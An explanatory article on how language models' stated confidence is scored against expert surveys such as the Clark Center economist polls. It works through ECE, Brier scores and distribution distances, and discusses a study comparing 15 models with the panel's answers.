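# Comparing language models' stated confidence with surveyed expert opinion

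## What is compared when a model's confidence is set against expert opinion?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a level of confidence to almost any answer, such as "80%", "8 out of 10" or "very likely". When a question has a known answer, anyone can check that confidence against the facts. But people also ask models questions without a known answer, such as how strongly the evidence ties a chemical to cancer. For these questions, the best available guide is often the opinion of specialists. Researchers have therefore given models questions that economists, climate scientists, philosophers and forecasters had already answered, and compared both the answers and the confidence attached to them.

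An economics poll shows what goes into such a comparison. The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, regularly polls more than 80 economists in the US and Europe. In 2018 it asked its US panel whether import tariffs are likely to be substantially more costly than they would have been 25 years earlier, because global supply chains now matter more. Panelists answered on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The Clark Center's *Trade Disruptions* page lists every vote. Of 43 panelists, 9 strongly agreed, 24 agreed, 4 were uncertain and none disagreed. One had no opinion and five did not answer. The 37 who voted had a mean confidence of about 6.

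Now give the same proposition to a model. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, did this with 885 Clark Center propositions and 15 models. Their prompt opened with "You are an expert academic economist" and asked for one of the five answers, a sentence or two of reasoning, and a confidence from 1 to 10. Suppose (the reply is invented) that a model returns "Agree", confidence 8. Most of the panel agreed, so the model looks right. Its 8 is above the panel's 6, so it also looks too sure of itself. Neither conclusion follows yet, because the comparison involves five different quantities:

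- the model's answer, here "agree";
- its stated confidence, meaning the certainty it expresses in that answer, whether as a number, a scale point or a phrase (here 8 out of 10);
- the panel's vote share, meaning the fraction of the panel that picks a given answer;
- the confidence that individual experts report, which in this poll ran from 1 to 10;
- the truth, meaning whether tariffs really are substantially more costly than they would have been.

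### Votes, ratings and credences

Even the vote share depends on the choice of denominator. "Agree" was the most common answer, chosen by 56% of the whole panel and 65% of those who voted. The Clark Center's *Methodology* page describes two ways of reporting a poll. The unweighted graphs keep the people who did not answer in the denominator. The weighted graphs drop them and count each vote in proportion to the panelist's confidence. For this poll, the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* reports weighted figures of 61% agreeing and 33% strongly agreeing. The combined share who agreed or strongly agreed is 77% of the whole panel, 89% of those who voted, or 94% when votes are weighted by confidence.

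The confidence ratings are harder to interpret. They seem closer to a measure of how firmly a panelist stands behind the vote, or how well they know the topic. They are not credences, the probabilities that a person or model gives to a claim being true. If they were, a 7 would mean a 70% probability that the proposition is true, but Abhijit Banerjee of MIT voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 7. Darrell Duffie of Stanford voted "agree" with a confidence of 2, and nobody who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true would agree with it.

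Vote share and credence can come apart badly. Suppose 95% of a panel lean toward a claim, each with a credence of 0.6, and the other 5% lean against it with a credence of 0.4. The vote share is 95%. The mean credence is

$$0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.59$$

A panel can be nearly unanimous that a claim is true even if every member thinks its probability is not far from 50%. The vote share can also be lower than the mean credence. If 60% of a panel assign a claim a probability of 0.95 and the other 40% assign it 0.45, the vote share is 60% but the mean credence is 75%. An outsider's credence should not necessarily match the mean either. If the experts on the near-unanimous panel had a mean credence of 0.6 but each drew on separate evidence, their agreement could justify a credence well above 0.6.

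Whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief, is unsettled. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that they do but find the current evidence inconclusive. They distinguish three ways in which researchers try to measure a model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model for a figure. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers: if the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, its confidence is measured as about 95%. Or they can read off the probability that the network assigns to the word "True" as its next output. These methods can give different numbers. Keeling and Street are particularly doubtful about the first, because a model produces text by random sampling and could have reported a different figure. Here, "stated confidence" means the reported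 figure, which is the one a chatbot's user sees, whether or not it reflects a credence.

### Kinds of expert record

In the Clark Center's polls, a fixed panel of specialists votes on short propositions. Other surveys cover a whole profession. In surveys of academic philosophers, for instance, respondents can "accept" a view or "lean toward" it, and the headline figure for each view adds the two groups together. Like the figure in the 95% example, it is a vote share that combines firm believers with people who only slightly favor the view.

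Unlike a survey, an assessment body issues a joint judgement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has teams of authors judge the literature and grade each finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules they follow. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* describes two separate metrics. "Confidence" is a qualitative grade based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees. The other metric expresses uncertainty as a probability. A study that asks a model to guess the IPCC's confidence level therefore compares the model's answer with a team's grade of the evidence rather than a vote share.

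The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, also grades evidence. The BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC*, a guide from a Belgian research group, lists IARC's four groups as carcinogenic to humans, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic, and not classifiable. The grade reflects how strong the evidence is that an agent is what IARC calls a hazard, meaning that it can cause cancer. It does not measure risk, which is the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. An agent in the top group can therefore still pose a small risk at the doses most people encounter.

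Forecasting panels come closest to supplying credences directly, because their members assign a probability to a future event, such as a recession next year. These forecasts can later be checked against what happened, so the panels provide the cleanest test of confidence, but only for questions whose answers will eventually be known.

### Three different requests

Studies also differ in what they ask the model to do, and they often don't distinguish between asking what it thinks, asking what experts think, and asking it to answer as an expert.

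In the earlier example, 95% of the panel lean toward a claim at a credence of 0.6. A model that has the poll result and weighs the evidence as the majority did should answer "What do you think?" by saying that the claim is probably true, at about 60%. "What do experts think?" calls for a consensus report, which states what experts believe rather than the speaker's own credence in the claim. The model should answer that nearly all of them lean toward it, and it can be close to certain of this because the poll result is a fact, possibly one in its training text. "Answer as an expert" calls for an imitation of one panel member, who would agree, at 60%. A figure of 95% or more would therefore be well founded in reply to the second request but far too high in reply to the other two.

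The third request is a form of persona prompting, or telling a model to answer as a described person. Gürdal and Torul's prompt is one example, as are several in *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in econometrics. Its prompts for labelling financial news headlines include "Answer this question as if you are an expert in finance", and they ask for a confidence between 0 and 1. They don't specify whether the model should report its own confidence or the imagined expert's. The difference affects what a good score means, because a persona prompt encourages the model to imitate someone. Keeling and Street quote a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

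The right comparison depends on what researchers ask the model for. Its own view should be compared with the truth, its report of expert consensus with the survey result, and its imitation of an expert with the replies of individual experts. If researchers ask for one of these but score it by the standard for another, that mismatch alone could produce a gap between the model and the panel.

### Calibration and two ways to score it

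Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the standard example of a weather forecast: of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out rainy. For a model that answers questions, the condition is

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single reply, such as "agree, 8 out of 10", cannot be well or badly calibrated by itself.

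Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the condition into a number. Sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that are correct, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model names the capitals of 20 countries, and we check its answers against an atlas. It states 90% confidence on ten answers and gets seven right. On the other ten, it states 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and each group holds half the answers,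 so the ECE is 0.10. The model is overconfident on the first group, meaning that its stated confidence is higher than the share of answers it gets right.

ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on how the answers are grouped. Pavlovic calculates an ECE of about 0.10 for nine answers in five groups, but about 0.18 for the same answers in ten groups. A model that has learned very little can also score well. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

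The Brier score avoids the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

In the capitals example, a correct answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all 20 answers is 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% throughout. If it had stated 70% on the first ten, its average would have dropped to 0.225. The score can also differ between models with the same ECE. The model that always answers "cat" and one that states 90% and is right nine times in ten both have an ECE of zero, but the first scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.09.

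The error is squared so that stating one's real credence gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being correct, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest exactly at $p = q$. Statisticians call such a measure a strictly proper scoring rule, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the Brier score as a standard instance.

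Both measures need probabilities, so Gürdal and Torul divide ratings out of ten by ten, which turns an 8 into 0.8. This convention is reasonable, but the Clark Center describes its scale only as running from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest level, and not as a probability. With this conversion, a rating of 1 on a five-option question would mean a 10% chance of being correct, which is lower than the 20% chance from picking an option at random.

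### Why contested questions are the hard case

Both scores also require an answer key to mark each answer right or wrong. An atlas provides one for questions about capitals, but nobody has one for the tariff proposition, partly because two economists could accept the same cost estimates and still disagree about whether the increase is "substantial". Since September 2022 the Clark Center has reserved that word for effects large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, which helps but still leaves room for judgement.

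Without an answer key, researchers usually score a model against the panel's most common answer. This choice seems to matter little on the tariff question, since no panelist took the opposite side. But the Clark Center (2025) also asked its European panel whether the US would substantially reduce its trade deficit by matching its tariffs to other countries' tariffs, value-added taxes and non-tariff barriers. Weighted by confidence, the leading answer drew 39%, and two others drew 29% and 28%. A model that picks the leading answer counts as correct, although most of the weighted vote went elsewhere. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that, on a narrowly divided question, their own scoring conflates siding with the dominant view and being right.

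The substitution also distorts the confidence score. Suppose a model picks the leading answer on many questions like this one and states 40% each time, in line with the panel. Because it is "correct" every time, the score treats it as badly underconfident, and it would score better by claiming near certainty on questions that split the experts. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a model that perfectly reproduces the human vote split still comes out as miscalibrated against the majority answer. Scoring against the split itself would remove that penalty, but it would treat a vote share as the probability that the claim is true. For the panel where 95% lean toward a claim at 0.6, the vote share is 0.95 while the probability those experts assign is 0.6.

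## How can confidence be scored when the experts disagree?

Suppose that 40 economists vote on a proposition: 4 strongly agree, 16 agree, 12 are uncertain, 8 disagree and none strongly disagree. A model answers "agree" and states a confidence of 0.8. The modal (most common) answer is also "agree", although 24 of the 40 economists picked something else. Whether 0.8 was a good confidence to state depends on what the answer has to match. The Brier score for this reply is 0.04 against the modal answer and averages 0.40 against an expert drawn at random, but nobody can compute it against the truth.

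### Scores that ignore confidence

The simplest scores depend only on the model's answer. Gürdal and Torul use three, including exact match and near match. An exact match means the model picked the modal answer, as it did here. A near match also accepts answers one step away on the scale, so "strongly agree" and "uncertain" would have counted too. This is lenient, because a model that always answered "uncertain" would miss only when the modal answer was at one end of the scale.

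The third score is the correlation between the model's answers and the panel's mean answer. If "strongly disagree" is 1 and "strongly agree" is 5, the mean of the 40 votes is

$$\frac{4 \times 5 + 16 \times 4 + 12 \times 3 + 8 \times 2}{40} = 3.4$$

Over many questions, the correlation is high if the model's answers rise and fall with these means. A constant gap doesn't lower it, so a model whose answers were all one step too favorable could still have a perfect correlation. The mean also doesn't show how the votes were spread. A panel with 24 members strongly agreeing and 16 strongly disagreeing has a mean of 3.4 as well.

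A model's rank can depend on which of these scores is used. In Gürdal and Torul's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked seventh of 15 models on exact matches but first on near matches.

A few votes can also change the modal answer. If two of the 16 economists who agreed had voted "uncertain" instead, the two answers would have tied at 14 votes each. If three had, "uncertain" would have become the modal answer, and the model's answer would have been scored as wrong instead of right. Ties are common when disagreement is heavy. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,310 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated for severity by five people. For 15.5% of the comments, no single severity level received the most ratings, so the researchers had to leave these out of their majority scoring. They also found that models with similar accuracy against the majority label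 could differ greatly in how well they matched the full spread of ratings.

### Adding the confidence

If the modal answer counts as correct, the model's Brier score is $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, close to the perfect score of 0 that a stated confidence of 1.0 would have received.

Now draw one of the 40 experts at random, and count the model as correct only if that expert also answered "agree". This happens 40% of the time, so the expected score is

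$$0.4 \times (0.8 - 1)^2 + 0.6 \times (0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.016 + 0.384 = 0.40$$

The model would have done best by stating 0.4, which scores 0.24 on average. The stated figure therefore scores better near 1.0 under one rule and near 0.4 under the other. Scored against the truth, the model gets 0.04 if "agree" is the right answer and 0.64 if it is not.

The random-expert score depends on how researchers treat the answer scale. The calculation above counts an economist who strongly agrees as a mismatch, even though that answer is on the same side as the model's. If researchers combine the two favorable answers, half the panel matches the model and the expected score improves to 0.34. If they also drop the uncertain votes, 20 of the remaining 28 match and the score is 0.21. None of these methods is obviously wrong, so a study needs to report which one it used.

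Modal-answer scoring has a further problem when researchers use it to compare models with the experts, because any expert who votes with a minority is wrong by definition. On this proposition the panel's accuracy is 40%, while any model that picks "agree" gets 100%. This makes it hard to interpret Gürdal and Torul's finding that most of their models were better calibrated than the economists under this rule. It would be fairer to score each model against a randomly drawn panelist's answer, and each economist against a randomly drawn colleague's.

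In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) measured how much the calibration of stated confidence depends on the target it is scored against. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech and gave a confidence from 0 to 100%. For offensive language, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these confidence figures was 0.160 against the majority of human annotators and 0.218 against an individual annotator. For hate speech, it was 0.111 and 0.163. Against the model's own answer on another run of the same prompt, the ECE was only 0.074 to 0.096, so stated confidence tracked the models' consistency better than it tracked human agreement. Reiter and colleagues name the target for every ECE they report and note that a low ECE does not establish that the target is correct.

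### The argument that ECE does not apply

Baan and colleagues argue that expected calibration error (ECE) is unsuitable wherever people inherently disagree, because even a model that exactly reports how people split would be scored as miscalibrated against the majority answer.

The error can be large. Take a set of two-option questions on which people always split 60/40, and a model that always gives the majority option 0.6. Its accuracy against the majority is 1.0, so

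$$\text{ECE} = |1.0 - 0.6| = 0.4$$

Baan and colleagues showed on the ChaosNLI dataset that a model can have a far better ECE than the human vote itself. For each pair of sentences in the dataset, 100 people judged whether the first made the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Some pairs divide people almost evenly. Told that an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom", 35 people judged it correct that she was sewing, 34 judged it incorrect and 31 chose neither. An artificial "oracle" that reported the vote shares exactly had an accuracy of 1.00 and an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task, had an accuracy of 0.74 but a lower ECE, at 0.14. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a single fitted number to make its probabilities more or less extreme, and RoBERTa's ECE fell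 to 0.03.

This experiment used the network's internal probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for stated confidence. The argument holds only if the disagreement is inherent to the question. If 40% of people had misread the question, it would be sensible to score against the majority answer, and Baan and colleagues concede that separating real disagreement from noise is difficult.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of grading in education, reports the ECE of stated confidence separately for 1,887 decisions on which the annotators were unanimous and 213 on which they split two to one. ECE rose from 0.051 on the unanimous decisions to 0.209 on the split ones for Claude Haiku, and from 0.066 to 0.374 for Gemini Lite. The paper suggests that the models' uncertainty on split cases was at least partly appropriate, which may be true, but ECE would also rise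 if the models stayed just as sure on those cases and missed the majority answer more often.

### Comparing whole distributions

Instead of ECE, Baan and colleagues compare the model's probabilities with the human vote shares question by question. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability $q_c$ and the vote share $p_c$ for each option $c$:

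$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |q_c - p_c|$$

The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the panel's is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each answer. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A model that states "agree, 0.8" has not given a full distribution, so researchers have to ask for one, sample many answers or assume where the remaining 0.2 goes. Suppose the model puts it all on "uncertain", while the panel splits 0.1 "strongly agree", 0.4 "agree", 0.3 "uncertain" and 0.2 "disagree". The differences are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8, so the distance is 0.4.

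Their second measure compares entropy, which is higher when votes are spread out. Using natural logarithms, entropy is 1.28 for the panel and 0.50 for the model, so the model is too certain. But entropy ignores which options get the votes, so a model could match the panel's entropy while favoring the wrong answers. The third measure is the share of questions on which the model ranks all the options in the same order as people.

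Total variation distance treats the options as unordered, so it ignores how far apart two answers are on an agreement scale. Suppose one model reports the 40-expert split correctly, except that it moves the 10% who strongly agree to "agree". Another moves them to "strongly disagree". Both are at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the panel, although the second error is much worse. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, multiplies the share moved by the number of scale points it travels, which gives 0.1 for the first model and 0.4 for the second. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) adopted this distance for rating scales in a competition on predicting annotators' disagreements.

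Earlier rounds of that competition used cross-entropy, a penalty based on the logarithm of the model's probabilities, but the organizers dropped it because it had several counterintuitive properties. The 40-expert example shows two oddities in the formula. A model that reported the split exactly would score 1.28, while an exact report of a unanimous vote would score zero. The model that gives "disagree" zero probability would get an infinite penalty, because eight economists chose that answer.

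Temperature scaling looks less effective under the distribution measures. It cut RoBERTa's ECE by more than three quarters, but lowered the model's average total variation distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer severe errors, but also fewer questions on which the model matched the human votes almost exactly. To see how well a model could realistically do, Baan and colleagues took 20 of the 100 votes on each question and treated their split as a prediction. These samples came far closer to the full vote than RoBERTa did, with or without temperature scaling.

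### Keeping ECE but changing the answer key

Tao and colleagues agree that the majority answer is the wrong target, but they would keep ECE. They draw one label at random for each item, in proportion to the annotators' votes, and compute ECE as if the drawn labels were the answer key. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. The model that reports a 60/40 split now matches the drawn label about 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.6, so its ECE is close to zero. For the 40-expert proposition, the gap between the model's confidence and the chance of a match is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. They argue that the measure captures the overconfidence a user would experience when comparing each prediction with a single annotator's label.

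This answers the 60/40 objection, but a model that states the same confidence everywhere can still have an ECE of zero. If people split 90/10 on half the questions and 50/50 on the other half, a model that always states 0.7 has an ECE of zero despite being 20 points off on every question. Tao and colleagues therefore add two scoring rules that use the full distribution. One is a form of cross-entropy, and the other is a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares, so a model that reports the split exactly scores zero. In the 40-expert example, with the spare 0.2 on "uncertain", the Brier score version comes to $0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.22$.

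Their first experiment used artificial data in three clusters, two of which had clear labels. In the third, annotators would split 70/30, but the majority label was always the same. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. It made the model more confident everywhere, including in the third cluster, where it should have been less confident.

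Tao and colleagues then used real human votes, from ChaosNLI and a set of small photographs with about 51 labels each. Here fitting to the majority no longer made calibration worse, because the uncorrected models were so overconfident that any softening helped. On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling cut one model's ECE against drawn labels from 27.8% to 10.6%. A more flexible correction method gave an ECE of 11.6% when fitted to the majority labels and 2.6% when fitted to the full vote shares. Since only the target differed, this is good evidence that the majority label was the problem.

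They also found that fitting the correction's temperature to one randomly chosen vote per item worked about as well as fitting it to the full distribution of votes, in all eight combinations of dataset and model. The errors of individual votes average out over thousands of items.

### From annotators to experts

The argument against using the modal answer also applies to expert panels, because it relies only on arithmetic. Researchers can also choose an economist at random as easily as an annotator.

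Expert panels are small, however, which adds noise to any score computed question by question. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, warn that the three to five labels per item in most language datasets are too few for a model to learn what a crowd thinks. Forty votes are much better, but still noisy. If the whole profession splits exactly as the 40 experts do, the total variation distance between a random panel of 40 and the profession will average about 0.1. A model that matched the profession's split perfectly would therefore still appear to be off by about 0.1 on average.

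The randomly drawn label itself is harder to transfer. Tao and colleagues call it the "true label", which is defensible for some annotation tasks. For example, whether a tweet is offensive may depend only on how people take it. But economists' votes don't determine whether tariffs have become more costly. Suppose a model has excellent evidence for that proposition, which the panel lacks, and is justified in stating 0.95. Its expected Brier score against a random expert is 0.54, worse than the 0.40 it would get by stating 0.8.

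"Uncertain" votes are also hard to score. An economist who votes "uncertain" is usually unsure whether the proposition is true, which it may still be, whereas a ChaosNLI annotator who picks "neither" is giving a substantive answer about two sentences. Counting the 12 uncertain economists as mismatches treats them the same as the 8 who disagree.

Experts may also belong to different schools of thought. Baan and colleagues assume that annotators draw their answers independently from one common distribution, but acknowledge that subgroups would violate this assumption. If 80% of one school chose "agree" and nobody in another school of equal size did, the overall share would be 40%, which describes neither school. Where the votes are public, as in the Clark Center's polls, researchers could instead test whether a model predicts how each panelist voted. Leonardelli and colleagues' competition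 included a similar task, predicting how each annotator answered.

Evidence from specialists is also limited. Tao and colleagues tested two sets of skin images, and ECE against drawn labels again fell sharply once they used the full distribution. But they simulated the dermatologists' labels from typical rates of confusion between diagnoses, so disagreement depended only on the diagnosis and not on how difficult each image was. Bodies such as the IPCC and IARC publish one agreed grade, so there is no vote distribution to draw labels from, and a model's guess can only be scored on whether it matches the grade, comes close or misses.

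### Which score answers which question

In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) trace much of the confusion to two readings of the same number. A probability of 0.8 can mean that the model has an 80% chance of being right, or that 80% of people would give this answer. They argue that one distribution cannot serve both purposes well. Researchers studying stated confidence can ask the model for both figures. A model could state, without contradiction, that a proposition is 80% likely to be true and that 40% of economists would choose "agree".

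| Score | In the 40-expert example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the modal answer | Match | Did the model pick the panel's most common answer? |
| Match within one scale point | Match | Was it at most one step away? |
| Correlation with the panel mean | Needs many questions | Do its answers rise and fall with the panel's average? |
| Brier score or ECE, modal answer correct | Brier 0.04 | Does its confidence fit how often it picks the most common answer? |
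| Brier score or ECE, random expert correct | Expected Brier 0.40 | Does its confidence fit how often an expert would give the same answer? |
| Distance between distributions | 0.4, with the spare 0.2 on "uncertain" | Does it know how the panel is split? |
| Brier score or ECE against the truth | Brier 0.04 or 0.64, unknown which | Does its confidence fit how often its answers are true? |

Modal-answer scoring suits the question "How likely is it that this was the panel's most common answer?" A model that has memorized the poll results should answer with a probability near 1, even if the panel was deeply divided. Gürdal and Torul ask a different question in their persona prompt.

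## Do models agree with economists, and are they surer than the economists are?

Gürdal and Torul compared 15 language models with economists on the Clark Center's economics polls. The models chose the panel's modal answer 45% to 65% of the time, and each stated more confidence on average than the economists did. Yet 13 of the 15 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the economists. Models can be more confident and still have a lower ECE because of how ECE treats an economist's low confidence ratings, and their lower ECE is weaker evidence in their favor than it seems.

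### How the panel works

The University of Chicago's business school launched the US panel in September 2011 as the IGM Economic Experts Panel. Gordon and Dahl (2013) studied its first 80 questions in *Views among Economists*. The seven top US economics departments were equally represented, and each week the members received a statement on a current question. They had usually seen a draft and could object to vague wording. One statement on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, that the bailouts of GM and Chrysler lowered unemployment at the end of 2010, is a claim about cause and effect. Another, that the government should do more to shrink the largest banks, also depends on what people value.

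*Economists debate issues at new online policy forum* (2011) reproduces the panel's explanation of the two ways panelists can respond without taking a side. They vote "uncertain" when they know the topic but find the evidence on the exact claim ambiguous. They choose "no opinion" when the topic is so far from their expertise that they feel unqualified to vote.

Panelists rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 10 on average in the panel's first year. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists' ratings were about 0.7 points higher than other panelists', and that ratings were about 1.2 points higher on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none. Economists with a PhD from Chicago gave ratings about 1.5 points higher than those with one from Berkeley, other things equal.

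Economists' confidence also varies with their political outlook. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, analyzed the ratings of 51 panelists and found that they were generally less confident on controversial issues. But economists whose votes consistently favored either free markets or state intervention were surer than their colleagues, though only on topics close to that divide.

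### How often the models match the panel

Gürdal and Torul collected 885 propositions published between November 2011 and January 2026. The US panel voted on 759 of them, and the rest came from the European panel and a separate panel of finance experts. The researchers left out questions that were not about economics or that contained links or images. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, one older and two newer from each.

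Every model received the same persona prompt, once per proposition, at a temperature of 0. This setting makes a model give its most probable output, so repeated runs should give nearly identical answers. Extended reasoning was off, except in two DeepSeek models that reason by default. The results therefore mostly reflect answers given without extended reasoning to a single wording of the prompt.

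Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the panel's modal answer most often, at 64.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63.6%. xAI's Grok 4.1 came last at 45.2%, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, Grok 4. Most misses were small, and 14 of the 15 models landed within one scale point of the modal answer at least 85% of the time. Correlations with the panel's mean answer ranged from 0.51 to 0.78. All 15 models did worse on propositions about what should be done than on those about what is the case, by between 2.7 and 15.6 percentage points.

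A 60% match rate is hard to judge without a baseline. A program that always answered "agree" would match about 41% of the economists' individual votes. It would probably match a larger share of the modal answers, since "agree" is the most common vote overall.

That 41% differs from the study's own figure of 33.3%, which keeps non-voters in the denominator. The study's headline count of 45,983 expert responses seems to include them as well, because only 37,738 responses carry a confidence rating. The remaining 18% or so corresponds to the 17.9% who had no opinion or abstained. The prompt gave the models no such option, so the fair comparison is with economists who voted. Dividing each published share by 0.821 gives the middle column:

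| Answer | All economists | Economists who voted | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | | |

Gürdal and Torul say the models chose "agree" nearly twice as often as the economists. Counting only economists who voted, the models' rate is about one and a half times as high, and most of that difference comes from the models almost never choosing "strongly agree". The models chose one of the two favorable answers 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the economists. The gap was larger for unfavorable answers, which the models chose 27.5% of the time and the economists 17.9%. The models voted "uncertain" half as often as the economists.

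These averages combine models that answered very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" on about a third of the propositions, more often than the economists who voted did. Grok 4.1 answered "uncertain" on fewer than 1% and disagreed or strongly disagreed with about half.

### Are the models too sure?

The models' mean confidence was 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. The least confident model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 6.49. The gap of 1.7 points is more than twice the difference that Gordon and Dahl found between specialists and other panelists. It may be an underestimate, because economists who felt unqualified could decline to vote, and they would presumably have reported low confidence.

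A model can be justified in being surer than an economist, because panelists often vote on topics outside their own field and the model may have been trained on more of the relevant literature. Gürdal and Torul therefore divide the confidence ratings by ten and score them against the panel's most common answer. "Mean overconfidence" in the table below is mean confidence minus the share of answers that match the panel's most common one.

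| | Mean confidence | Matches modal answer | Mean overconfidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 0.054 | 0.218 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.247 |
| Grok 3 | 70.8% | 59.3% | 0.114 | 0.122 | 0.255 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 61.4% | 0.121 | 0.128 | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.1% | 54.8% | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
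| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.1% | 57.6% | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.9% | 58.1% | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.263 |
| Grok 4 | 77.4% | 59.0% | 0.184 | 0.187 | 0.269 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.5% | 56.0% | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 0.202 | 0.206 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.8% | 58.3% | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.282 |
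| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.7% | 51.6% | 0.210 | 0.212 | 0.296 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.300 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 0.389 | 0.391 | 0.396 |

Thirteen of the 15 models do better than the economists on expected calibration error (ECE), but only GPT-5.2 does better on mean overconfidence. Gürdal and Torul say the models can be overconfident and still have a low ECE because they do well on settled questions, which dominate the average. That may be right about the models, but it doesn't explain why the economists have a high ECE and low mean overconfidence.

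This happens because ECE counts gaps in both directions, while mean overconfidence lets them cancel. Suppose a panel's members match the modal answer half the time, whatever confidence they state. On half their votes they state 0.3, which is 0.2 too low, and on the other half 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. Their mean overconfidence is only 0.05, but their ECE is 0.25. A model that always states 0.7 and matches 55% of the time would score 0.15 on both measures. Its ECE would be better than the panel's, although its mean overconfidence would be three times as high.

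The published figures show how much of each kind of error the economists made. Let "over" be the part of the ECE from groups of ratings that were too high, and "under" the part from groups that were too low. Then

$$\text{over} + \text{under} = 0.218 \qquad \text{over} - \text{under} = 0.054$$

so "over" is 0.136 and "under" is 0.082. The same calculation for the average model gives 0.174 and 0.004. Models are almost never underconfident by this standard, whereas underconfidence makes up more than a third of the economists' ECE. If only the "over" part counted, five of the 15 models would beat the economists instead of 13.

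The economists' underconfidence probably comes in large part from reading their ratings as probabilities. An "agree" vote with a confidence rating of 2, like Darrell Duffie's on tariffs, is treated as a 20% chance of matching the panel, so the economist appears underconfident if such votes match more often than that. Gürdal and Torul also pool the ratings of 179 people, who use the scale differently, into a single row, while each model has its own row.

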